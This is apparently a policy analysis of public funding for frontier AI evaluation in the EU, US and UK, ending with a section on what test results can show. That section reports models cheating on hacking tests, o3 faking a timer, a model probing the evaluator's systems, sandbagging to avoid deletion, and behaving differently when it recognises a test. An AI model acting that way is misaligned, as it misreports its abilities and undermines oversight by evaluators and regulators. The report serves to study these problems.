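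Only organisations based in the EU or in eight other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea, could take part. An organisation based in one of these countries but controlled from outside them needed a guarantee approved by the Commission and its own government. The restriction protected the EU's strategic interests but excluded American organisations such as METR, which are among the most experienced at testing frontier models.

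### What KnoWare plans to do

KnoWare is almost certainly one of the winners of the call, although the Commission's published results do not name them. Its official record lists the larger call, and its subject closely matches this topic. SINTEF's *KnoWare* describes a project that runs from 2026 to 2029 with 13 partners from nine countries. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, coordinates it. The other partners include the universities of Leuven, Granada, Thessaloniki and Warwick, the University of Guelph in Canada, and several companies.

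KnoWare aims to detect a capability before it has fully formed, from early signs that the project calls "prefiguration". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a capability is prefigured when its building blocks are already present and modest changes, such as a somewhat larger model or a new tool, could plausibly complete it. For instance, a model might find a weakness in a network and write working attack code, but lose track of its plan when it has to combine the two. A tester who looked only at completed attacks would see no ability, even though better memory software might be enough to produce it.

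The researchers also want to avoid "emergence illusions", in which steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model has the same chance of completing each one. If that chance is 50%, the model completes the whole attack in about 0.1% of attempts, compared with 11% if the chance is 80% and 60% if it is 95%. A benchmark that records only complete attacks would show almost nothing for a long time and then a steep rise, whereas scoring each step would show the improvement from the start. KnoWare plans to borrow methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, to detect such gradual progress.

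The project's planned benchmark would include open-ended tasks and cover propensities as well as capabilities, by measuring whether a new capability is "aligned with human intent". The project also plans procedures for updating the tasks, a check on how quickly models reach the top of the scale, and guidance on managing systemic risk under the AI Act.

If this works, developers would have time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches their next tier of dangerous capability. But a model can have all the parts of an ability without combining them, so the method could raise false alarms. The researchers will have to show that the signs they find predict later abilities in models they did not use to develop the method.

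### Research that finishes after enforcement begins

The Commission acknowledges in the call text that traditional evaluation methods "often fail to capture the full spectrum of abilities" of general-purpose models. Yet Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The Commission does not explain which methods it considers traditional. The gap it describes probably extends beyond fixed sets of questions, because the call seeks new methods for forecasting capabilities and assessing misuse as well as better question sets. If the Commission meant only fixed question sets, the criticism would apply less to agent tasks and red-teaming, which the Code of Practice also lists.

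The projects will take years. The European Commission expects them to start at level 2 and reach level 5 on the EU's nine-level scale of "technology readiness". At level 2, researchers have formulated a concept. Level 3 is an experimental proof of the concept, level 4 is validation in a laboratory, and level 5 is validation in an environment that resembles the real one. At level 9, the technology has been proven in actual use.

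For a test of hacking ability, level 2 might be a paper explaining how the test could work, and level 5 a working version that researchers have checked on current models in a realistic network. The AI Office would still need to learn whether the test gives consistent results when others run it and whether developers can manipulate it. The scale fits software imperfectly, since researchers can publish a benchmark and others can use it long before anyone has fully validated it. Developers may therefore benefit from early results.

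Enforcement began in August 2026, but KnoWare won't finish until 2029. The funding process is slow because Horizon Europe allows up to five months to tell applicants the outcome and another three to sign a grant. AI models improve much faster. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy network, and OpenAI's two Astra models then solved it. A benchmark that a Horizon project designs in 2027 could be too easy before the project ends, so KnoWare's plan to keep changing the tasks is important.

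Defenders of the law can reply that the best available method is enough to base a legal duty on. Hospitals must screen donated blood even though every test misses some infections, and must adopt better tests as they appear. The phrase "state of the art" likewise makes the duty more demanding as the science improves. If legislators had waited for mature methods, developers could have released several more generations of models without any duty to test them.

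This is a good argument for requiring tests, but a weaker one for trusting a reassuring result. If methods often miss abilities, a developer can comply fully with the law and still overlook a dangerous one. The code calls for developers to add a safety margin for such errors, but they can hardly calculate a margin for an ability that their tests missed altogether. A developer accused of poor testing could also cite the Commission's own statement to argue that nobody had a better method.

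"Best available" also leaves open how much effort a developer must make. The AI Office, which enforces the duty, is still helping to work out how much testing is proportionate. It co-authored an article in the journal *Science* with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. According to Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), the article's central question is how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden.

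Some EU-backed work is closer to practical use. In October 2025, the JRC published Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues' *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. One study proposes a way to decide whether a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring it under the strictest rules. The method combines benchmark scores into one figure using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. The enforcement authority would then set a threshold by reference to an existing model.

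The proposal leaves the choice of threshold to the authority because it depends on law, policy and risk as well as statistics. It also calls for measures to stop companies from underperforming on purpose, and for experts from several fields to oversee the choice of benchmarks. It would update the method every six months, or about six times during a three-year research project.

### The AI Office's hired experts

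The AI Office needed help before 2029, so it also bought technical assistance. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the planned value of the contracts at €9.08 million. By the time the tender launched in July 2025, the estimate was €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which mainly supports the use of digital technology.

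The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Four cover the risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from how a model interacts with people and institutions. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for running complex agent tests.

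Contractors on the five risk lots have broadly similar tasks, though the amount of each varies:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to model the risk, write scenarios and set thresholds
- build new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use
- fit existing public tests into the same framework
- write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing the risk
- carry out red-teaming, human uplift studies and other complex evaluations on request
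- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques

The thresholds could be especially useful because, with its own, the AI Office would be better able to challenge a developer that has set its top tier of risk implausibly high. They would not bind the developer, though, and the notice describes them only as a guide to further work on evaluations.

Keeping the new tools private avoids the problem with the openly published Horizon benchmarks, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the tests for mistakes. The AI Office will need another form of review, such as giving several contractors the same tool and comparing their results.

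FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors will help analyze threats and build the tests. Over three years the group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

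SecureBio will add existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats that no current test covers. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the AI Office can tell whether a score of 60% on virology questions is below a student's level or above a specialist's.

The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports from EU procurement records that METR and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, won contracts in late 2025 to help with loss-of-control risks. The Commission also hired EquiStamp, an American company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks after helping the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

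These contracts started much sooner than the Horizon projects could, and the Commission chose at least some of the winners before its enforcement powers began. But the sums are modest. An equal split would give each lot about €1.6 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits. The AI Office could afford only a few studies on that scale unless developers provided free access.

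The contracts also show how few organisations have the relevant expertise. FAR.AI is a subcontractor on the manipulation lot as well, and EquiStamp is one on the CBRN lot. METR says its contract is a small part of its income. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. It has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

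METR is useful to a regulator largely because of this experience. But the AI Office may end up checking a developer's tests with methods from people who helped shape those tests, and so miss the same problems the tests missed.

### The promised European evaluation capacity

Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the need for some of this expertise and infrastructure in Europe as urgent. The Commission will issue a dedicated call to establish "an EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which must cover cybersecurity and may cover other areas such as biotechnology. The commitment has a date of 2027 but no stated budget.

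The new body would give developers a European option for external evaluation. It would test what models can do and how well developers' safeguards work, and would warn of new risks. Under the Code of Practice, developers must send the AI Office any reports they have from external evaluators, so the new body's findings would reach the regulator. The Commission stresses that the new body will not be a conformity assessment body, so it will not certify that a model complies with the law.

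The plan also includes a separate platform, due by the end of 2026 and developed by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the JRC, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can test AI for cyber defence. The platform will show whether a model is useful to defenders. The Commission does not intend it for checking compliance with the AI Act.

If Europe had more evaluators, fewer developers could use the Code of Practice's exception for those that cannot find a qualified one. The Commission will also propose criteria for who is qualified, which would make it harder for developers to reject a competent candidate. But if developers can still choose and pay their evaluators, the new body will face the same pressure to please its clients as private evaluators in California. Public funding could reduce that pressure if it covered the cost of the tests as well as of setting up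 the body.

The date is also ambitious. The AI Office's technical assistance contracts took less than six months from launch to the first awards, but the winners already had staff and methods. A new European body may have to recruit people AI companies also want to hire, and build systems secure enough to hold a dangerous model with its safeguards turned off.

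## Public money for evaluation research in the United States and Britain

The European Commission has to hire most of its testing expertise, whereas the United States and Britain already have government teams that test frontier models. Both countries pay for the tests and for research into how to test well. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's models on its Zero Energy network. Studying how well the results predict an attack on a company with a security team would be research into testing. Without such research, officials cannot tell how much weight to put on the results.

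### What Congress gave CAISI in 2026

In the 2026 US budget, NIST received $55 million for all its work on AI, including $10 million for CAISI, its testing centre. Some accounts mistakenly give the full $55 million as CAISI's funding.

The bill's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account $1.249 billion, about a third of it for local projects chosen by members of Congress. It specifies no amount for AI or CAISI. Section 4 gives legal recognition to the House Appropriations Committee chair's explanatory statement, which guides how agencies divide the money.

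According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, that statement sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and allows "up to $10,000,000" for expanding this work through CAISI. Because the CAISI figure is only a maximum, NIST could have followed the statement while spending much less than $10 million on the testing centre.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures of $56 million for AI in 2026 and an existing base of $11 million for CAISI. On either set of figures, CAISI gets about a fifth of the AI money.

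The other $45 million or so supports research on measuring how well AI systems perform and how reliable and secure they are. Its products include guidelines, benchmarks and standards. Much of this research is unrelated to dangerous abilities, but regulators need some of the same basic work. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model breaks into a practice network in fewer than 5% of attempts. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 failed attempts in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The developer therefore needs 59 straight failures to make its claim with 95% confidence, assuming the attempts are independent. Ten failures would prove very little. A guideline that settled such questions would let officials reject a weak result without arguing about statistics each time.

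### The 2027 request

For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $73 million for NIST's AI work. The request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and keep the rest of NIST's AI work at about $46 million, so the government would pay for many more tests but little more research on how to test.

In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put CAISI's new total at $28 million. The extra million probably comes from crediting CAISI with a $947,000 inflation adjustment for the whole AI programme.

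About $11 million of the increase is for rapid tests of American and foreign models, covering performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million is for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST wants to create 34 posts, which would roughly double CAISI's staff. The new posts include five evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive hacking and one "AI standards architect". Most of the scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, and NIST would compete with AI companies to hire them.

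Little of the increase would reach universities through grants, which account for $829,000 of it. Another $3 million would go to research and development contracts, and most of the rest would pay for CAISI's own staff, equipment and services.

NIST measures what the extra $16 million would achieve by the number of test reports on frontier models that it publishes. It expects to publish eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it, and 12 a year instead of five from 2029. CAISI also does a lot of work that it does not publish, and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, so the increase may be better value than $16 million for four extra reports suggests.

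The target also fits badly with the reported June instruction that CAISI stop publishing its assessments. If that instruction stands, CAISI could spend the whole increase on useful tests and still miss its target, and outside researchers would learn nothing from the results.

The request would fund this growth while shrinking the rest of NIST. It would cut biotechnology by 35% and quantum science by 32% from what those programmes would need to continue at their present level. The biotechnology cut could also affect AI testing, because experts in biological measurement can help judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

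Congress does not have to accept any of this. Gates and Szakal report that a House draft gave NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested. That total does not show how much CAISI would get. As of June, the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final budget.

### AI Forge and the test beds

In 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, and DARPA, the military's research agency, announced AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to work on related problems. CAISI works closely with both agencies on it. They did not announce a total budget.

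AI Forge is meant to produce methods, and most of these would help people understand or control a model rather than measure its abilities. NSF lists 15 research challenges in three areas:

- interpretability, which means making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to the people who use it
- control, which includes tools that provide verifiable evidence that a model stays within set limits
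- adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when someone is deliberately attacking it

Some of this could still improve capability evaluations. A tester who can follow what happens inside a model is more likely to notice if it is deliberately underperforming. Robustness research could also show whether a safeguard that survived one red team would survive a more skilled one. But AI Forge is a national security programme. Officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges, along with representatives of frontier AI companies, so the methods may suit military users better than a regulator of consumer products.

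NSF has also given more than $2 million in planning grants for "AI-ready test beds", real-world sites where researchers can test AI systems. Cornell University is planning a test bed on farms, Rutgers University one for wireless networks, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, one for disaster response. The University of Michigan plans to improve an existing site for self-driving vehicles.

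These grants will produce plans and eventually test sites, but no results on whether a frontier model can help build a weapon. They address a different weakness of evaluations, that a system can do well in a laboratory and badly outside it. A farm or a road network has faults, delays and people who do unexpected things. Zero Energy had no real users, so a similar test site for cyber defence would be useful. However, it would not be safe to let a model attack a network that people depend on.

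### Britain's contracts

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) pays for AISI, which is one of its directorates. AISI has its own engineers and also buys tests and research from outside.

In October 2024 AISI hired a small company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund for buying evaluations, which DSIT (2025) describes as programs that assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number it had. The contract, worth £2.3 million (DSIT, 2025), ended in March 2025. The award notice does not separate administration costs from payments to the people who wrote the evaluations.

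A larger contract followed on 1 July 2025, when Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, became AISI's partner for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy. The contract was worth £5 million before VAT (sales tax), twice the first estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Quality counted for 70% of a bid's score and price for 20%, which is sensible when a cheap test that misses a dangerous ability could be worse than no test at all.

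AISI received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. That suggests a larger market than the EU's contracts did, because several organisations appear in those more than once. However, the number of bidders does not show how many could do the work well.

Britain's main investment in measurement itself is the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) puts the contract at £12.6 million including VAT, or £10.5 million without it, from April 2026 to March 2030. The centre has four tasks:

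- help others create new tools for testing AI systems
- research good practice and ways of measuring performance, mainly for highly capable systems
- support companies that develop and check products and services for AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system is trustworthy
- share knowledge among those companies, measurement scientists and other countries

The centre should therefore produce methods and tools, while AISI continues to test particular models. The centre's methods could also be useful abroad, for example by giving California's auditors a recognised standard for eliciting dangerous abilities.

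DSIT awarded this contract without inviting competing bids, saying that competition was absent for technical reasons and that there was no reasonable alternative. This justification is questionable for the research, since AISI's contract had drawn 18 bids a few months earlier. It is more convincing for the centre's role in coordinating the field, because few other bodies have a national measurement institute's standing with industry and foreign counterparts.

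### The amounts compared

The table separates research on measurement from the building and running of tests, although several programmes include both. American fiscal years run from October to September.

| Programme | Funder | Amount | Period | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research on measurement** | | | | |
| NIST's AI work outside CAISI | US Congress | about $45 million | fiscal 2026 | guidelines, benchmarks, standards |
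| The same, as requested | US Congress | about $46 million | fiscal 2027 | guidelines, benchmarks, standards |
| AI Forge | NSF, DARPA and partners | not announced | from 2026 | methods |
| AI-ready test beds | NSF | over $2 million | planning stage | plans for test sites |
| Centre for AI Measurement | DSIT | £12.6 million (£10.5 million before VAT) | April 2026 to March 2030 | methods and tools |
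| **Building and running tests** | | | | |
| CAISI | US Congress | $10–11 million | fiscal 2026 | test results |
| CAISI, as requested | US Congress | $27 million | fiscal 2027 | test results, some research |
| AISI's evaluation fund | DSIT | £2.3 million | October 2024 to March 2025 | new tests |
| AISI's cyber and autonomy partner | DSIT | £5 million before VAT | from July 2025 | research and tests |

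The United States appears to spend far more on measurement than on tests, but NIST's $45 million covers AI of every kind. The Centre for AI Measurement focuses more on highly capable systems and has about £2.6 million a year before VAT. The EU's research call offered €7 million in total for new evaluation methods.

A single large study can take a noticeable share of a testing budget. The $400,000 in model credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in is equal to roughly 4% of CAISI's 2026 budget. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol used the equivalent of more than 700,000 chip-hours, which at $1 an hour would cost an amount equal to 6% or 7% of that budget.

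### Whether the money can keep up with the models

A federal budget takes more than a year to prepare. In June 2026 NIST was already working on its request for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. Nobody writing that request could know which models would need testing by then, or what they would be able to do. In the first half of 2026 alone, two models became the first to complete AISI's 32-step network attack.

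The money can also arrive late. The Senate passed the 2026 budget on 15 January, three and a half months into the fiscal year. In 2025 NIST received $51 million for AI but committed $38.2 million of it. NIST can carry over the rest, and it planned to commit about $70 million in 2026. But a test that a government could have run in 2025 is much less useful a year later, when developers have replaced the model.

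A government can get evaluation work started faster through contracts, as Britain has done. AISI used a list of approved suppliers for its evaluation fund. Bids closed on 9 October 2024 and work began on 21 October, whereas a Horizon Europe grant can take eight months to reach that stage.

Speed matters most for the tests themselves, because models quickly become too capable for them. A permanent team with its own computers suits this work better than a three-year grant, because the team can start when a developer offers access. No grant programme could have used the four days of access that AISI had to GPT-6.2 Astra.

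Evaluation methods can outlast the models they are used to test. The calculation that requires 59 failures in a row will work as well for next year's model as for this year's, and so will a sound procedure for checking whether test questions have leaked into the training data. Four years is a reasonable funding period for such research, and researchers who have to apply for money every six months will probably avoid the hardest problems.

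However, methods can become outdated too. A procedure designed for a thousand separate questions is little help in evaluating an agent that works for 42 hours and changes its plan as it goes, so a long programme needs to be able to change direction. AI Forge tries to allow for this by revisiting its list of challenges every six months. That should help with new projects, but a university team halfway through an experiment cannot usefully switch topics twice a year.

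### Who else pays

Developers pay for much of evaluation by testing their own models and giving outsiders access and credits. AI Forge would also bring developers into publicly funded research. NSF says a forum of universities, companies and government officials will "fund, guide and manage" the university projects. A nonprofit will administer the forum.

The companies have resources that universities need, including their most capable models and the computing power to run them. Researchers who work only with older public models may develop methods that fail on newer ones. But companies that help choose and manage the projects could steer money away from research likely to embarrass them. They could do this without suppressing any findings, by preferring a project on making models more robust to one that shows how easily a tester can be misled. The announcement leaves open whether a company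 could block a project or delay its publication. A clear rule against both would remove much of the risk.

Public computing power could also reduce the dependence. MacKenzie reports in *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS* that the 2026 budget includes $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power, datasets and support. An evaluator could use it to study open-weight models, but would still need the developer's consent to test closed models without their safeguards.

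Philanthropic foundations also fund evaluation research, particularly at nonprofits such as METR that refuse payment from AI companies. A foundation does not sell the model under test, so it gains nothing from a lenient report. It can still shape the field by paying for work on the risks it cares about most. If a few foundations worry mainly about loss of control over AI, evaluators may develop good tests for that risk but poor ones for fraud or discrimination.

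Government money comes with its own conditions. NIST's stated aims in its request for CAISI include the global adoption of American AI and America's "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. NIST also wants CAISI to examine Chinese frontier models and to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". A centre with those aims has a reason to be harder on a Chinese model than on an American one, even if its scientists are scrupulous. If CAISI published its methods and applied the same tests to both, outsiders could check for this bias.

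The government is also gaining more say over publication. NIST will follow a new rule against spending federal money to publish research results unless a statute requires it or an agency approves it in advance. Researchers could presumably still post a paper online for free, but an evaluator with a federal grant may now need an official's approval before paying a journal to publish a result the government dislikes.

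## What evaluation results can and cannot show

Regulators who act on a capability evaluation usually assume that the score measures the ability the test is named after, that a model which fails lacks that ability, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. They must also assume that success in the test means danger outside it, and that someone other than the developer can check the result. Studies from 2025 and 2026 weaken all five assumptions, but they undermine conclusions drawn from a model's success much less than those drawn from its failure.

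### Whether a score measures the named ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several ordinary reasons why scores can be wrong. A model may have seen the questions in training (contamination), the answer key may contain mistakes, and a company may publish only its best results. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can also shift a model's score considerably, though it should make no difference.

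SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test of whether models can fix problems in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Remembered answers raise a model's score and rejected correct solutions lower it, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

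Researchers can combine many benchmarks so that the faults of each might cancel out. Psychologists do something similar with latent factor models, which look for a few underlying abilities that would explain a pattern of scores on many tests. But when researchers apply these methods to AI, Kearns finds that the main "ability" that emerges is largely a stand-in for the model's parameter count, which has no equivalent in people. Larger models do better at almost everything, and this hides the differences between particular skills.

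Kearns finds the same weakness in principal component analysis, which a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed as a way to identify models with high-impact capabilities. A regulator who used it might do a lot of work to get roughly the same information as a count of training compute provides. That information could be enough to decide whether a model belongs at the frontier, but not whether it is unusually good at virology.

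Kearns's method assumes that a model's size affects its abilities and that its abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than existing methods based on scaling laws. The data came from general reasoning tasks, so someone would have to repeat the work on dangerous abilities before a regulator could use it.

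The conclusion also depends on how the tester thinks a model's skills combine. Jo and Wilson describe methods from educational testing that estimate several skills separately. Some of these methods assume that a task requires every relevant skill, and others that any one of them is enough. For example, a model might be excellent at tricking employees into revealing passwords but poor at exploiting software flaws. With the same test scores, the model is dangerous if either skill is enough for a break-in, but not very dangerous if a break-in requires both. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers would document and justify such choices.

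Tests also become less useful over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses a question's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, from 0 to 1, is how predictable the question has become through leaks or deliberate optimisation. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, so a question is most useful when the best models only sometimes get it right. If every leading model now correctly answers the same 900 questions on a 1,000-question benchmark, two models that score 95% and 97% overall got 50 and 70 of the remaining 100 right. Their 2-point gap overall is therefore a 20-point gap on the only questions that still distinguish them.

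A correct answer may not come from the ability being tested. AISI examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in capture-the-flag hacking tests, and all five tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. For example, the models searched the internet for solutions or probed the test software for the answer. The true rates may be higher because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models was not a reliable check either, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

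In 2025, METR gave OpenAI's o3 a test that measured how fast a program ran. The model replaced the timer with code that reported very short times (The Decoder, *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*). A tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that o3 writes fast programs.

These problems affect practical tests less than they affect sets of questions. If a model takes control of a practice network, evaluators can conclude that it is able to do so without a theory of its skills, but they still have to read the record of the test and rule out a shortcut.

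For question sets, *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends a protected, independently controlled pool that experts keep renewing. The operators would publish how experts write and check the questions, but not the questions themselves. Renewing the pool gets more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. A company that builds a benchmark gets only part of its benefit to society, so it will tend to spend too little on it. The paper's evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform for expert labour that has an interest in the scarcity, but the case for public money would hold without that evidence.

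### Whether failure means inability

Suppose an evaluator runs a model against a practice network 100 times and the model never gets in. If the runs are independent and the model succeeds with probability p per run, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore rule out only success rates above about 3% per run. At a rate of 3%, the model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 runs (1 − 0.97^100).

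That 95% is close to the worst case consistent with the results, not a forecast. An evaluator who initially thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 runs at about 50%. An evaluator with good reasons to expect failure would put it lower. But even 50% is far from what most people would understand by "the model cannot do this".

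When every run has failed, more runs lower the highest success rate the model could still have, but slowly. That rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. They would cost about $500,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network. After only 12 runs, all failures, the model could still have a success rate of up to 22%.

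How much a low success rate matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program can run a model 1,000 times. If each run has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. But an attacker on a live network may be caught after the first few failures.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the model in the same way as the evaluator. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with better prompts, tools, time or further training. For example, a model might get into the network in 40% of runs with a certain scanning tool and never without it. An evaluator who leaves out the tool could record 3,000 failures and report a success rate below 0.1%. That rate would be correct for the setup tested, but it would badly understate what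 the model can do.

The gap between a model's measured and actual capability can be large, as AISI's figures for elicitation gains suggest, and an evaluator can't prove that it has closed. If a new setup improves the results, the old one was inadequate, but if it doesn't, somebody else may still find one that does. Attackers also have more time than evaluators, because they can keep working on a model for months after its release, with techniques that did not exist during the evaluation.

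A model can fail a test because the test itself is faulty. In one AISI hacking test, the institute had accidentally misconfigured the task, making it impossible. After failing, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. A table of results would have counted this as a failure without showing the misconfiguration or the attempted break-in.

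A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible in tests of dangerous capabilities. Someone could instruct the model to underperform, or the model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Frontier models can also adjust their performance to resemble that of weaker systems, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*.

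None of this shows that sandbagging explains any particular low score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging because GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. But small drops also happen by chance or as a side effect of training for other things. In December 2025 AISI published the results of testing ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Such methods matter to a regulator because a model that fails on purpose can get the same score as one that lacks the ability.

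Developers can fairly reply that if no number of failures counted as evidence, no test could clear a model and testing would have little point. Failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when it falls far short of success. If an attack has ten steps and the model can't complete the first, even with hints and further training on similar tasks, a cleverer prompt is unlikely to get it through all ten. A slightly better setup might be enough for a model that regularly completes nine.

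An evaluator can strengthen a claim that a model cannot do a task by scoring each step, helping the model with the hard ones, training it on the task, and inviting a second team to try a different setup. The report should give the upper limit on the success rate as well as the score. "No successes in 100 runs, so up to 3% per run with these tools" is much more useful to a regulator than "0%".

### Whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use

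Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under evaluation, is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Counting how often models mention being tested may miss much of their awareness of it. In AISI's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but revealed awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS. Its predecessor correctly identified evaluations 72% of the time and revealed awareness in 11% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish internally between evaluation and real use,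 at least in some layers of the network.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models can recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which covers OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), reports that each generation of OpenAI's models is better at spotting tests. A new model may therefore recognise a test that its predecessor did not. OpenAI warns that such recognition can lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

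Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take "covert actions" such as lying or secretly breaking rules. For o3, the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. When the researchers then edited the models' written reasoning, removing remarks about being in a test led to more covert actions and adding them led to fewer, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

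In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models remarked on being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

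Hsu and Arnesen think the model's guess about what the test measured mattered most. Models that correctly guessed they should respect warnings did so 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material respected warnings only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test only approximately matched the real cases, and the sample of six models was small.

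Other research suggests that the effect may be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may explain why the results differ so much. Regulators have no standard correction to apply, and a margin that assumed models always behave better in tests would have made OpenAI's warning test less accurate.

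Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its decisions. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company gives little idea of how the choices changed or by how much. This criticism is fair, because the changes behind the 43% could range from a harmless increase in politeness to hiding a willingness to steal passwords. One outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model spoke so often about being tested.

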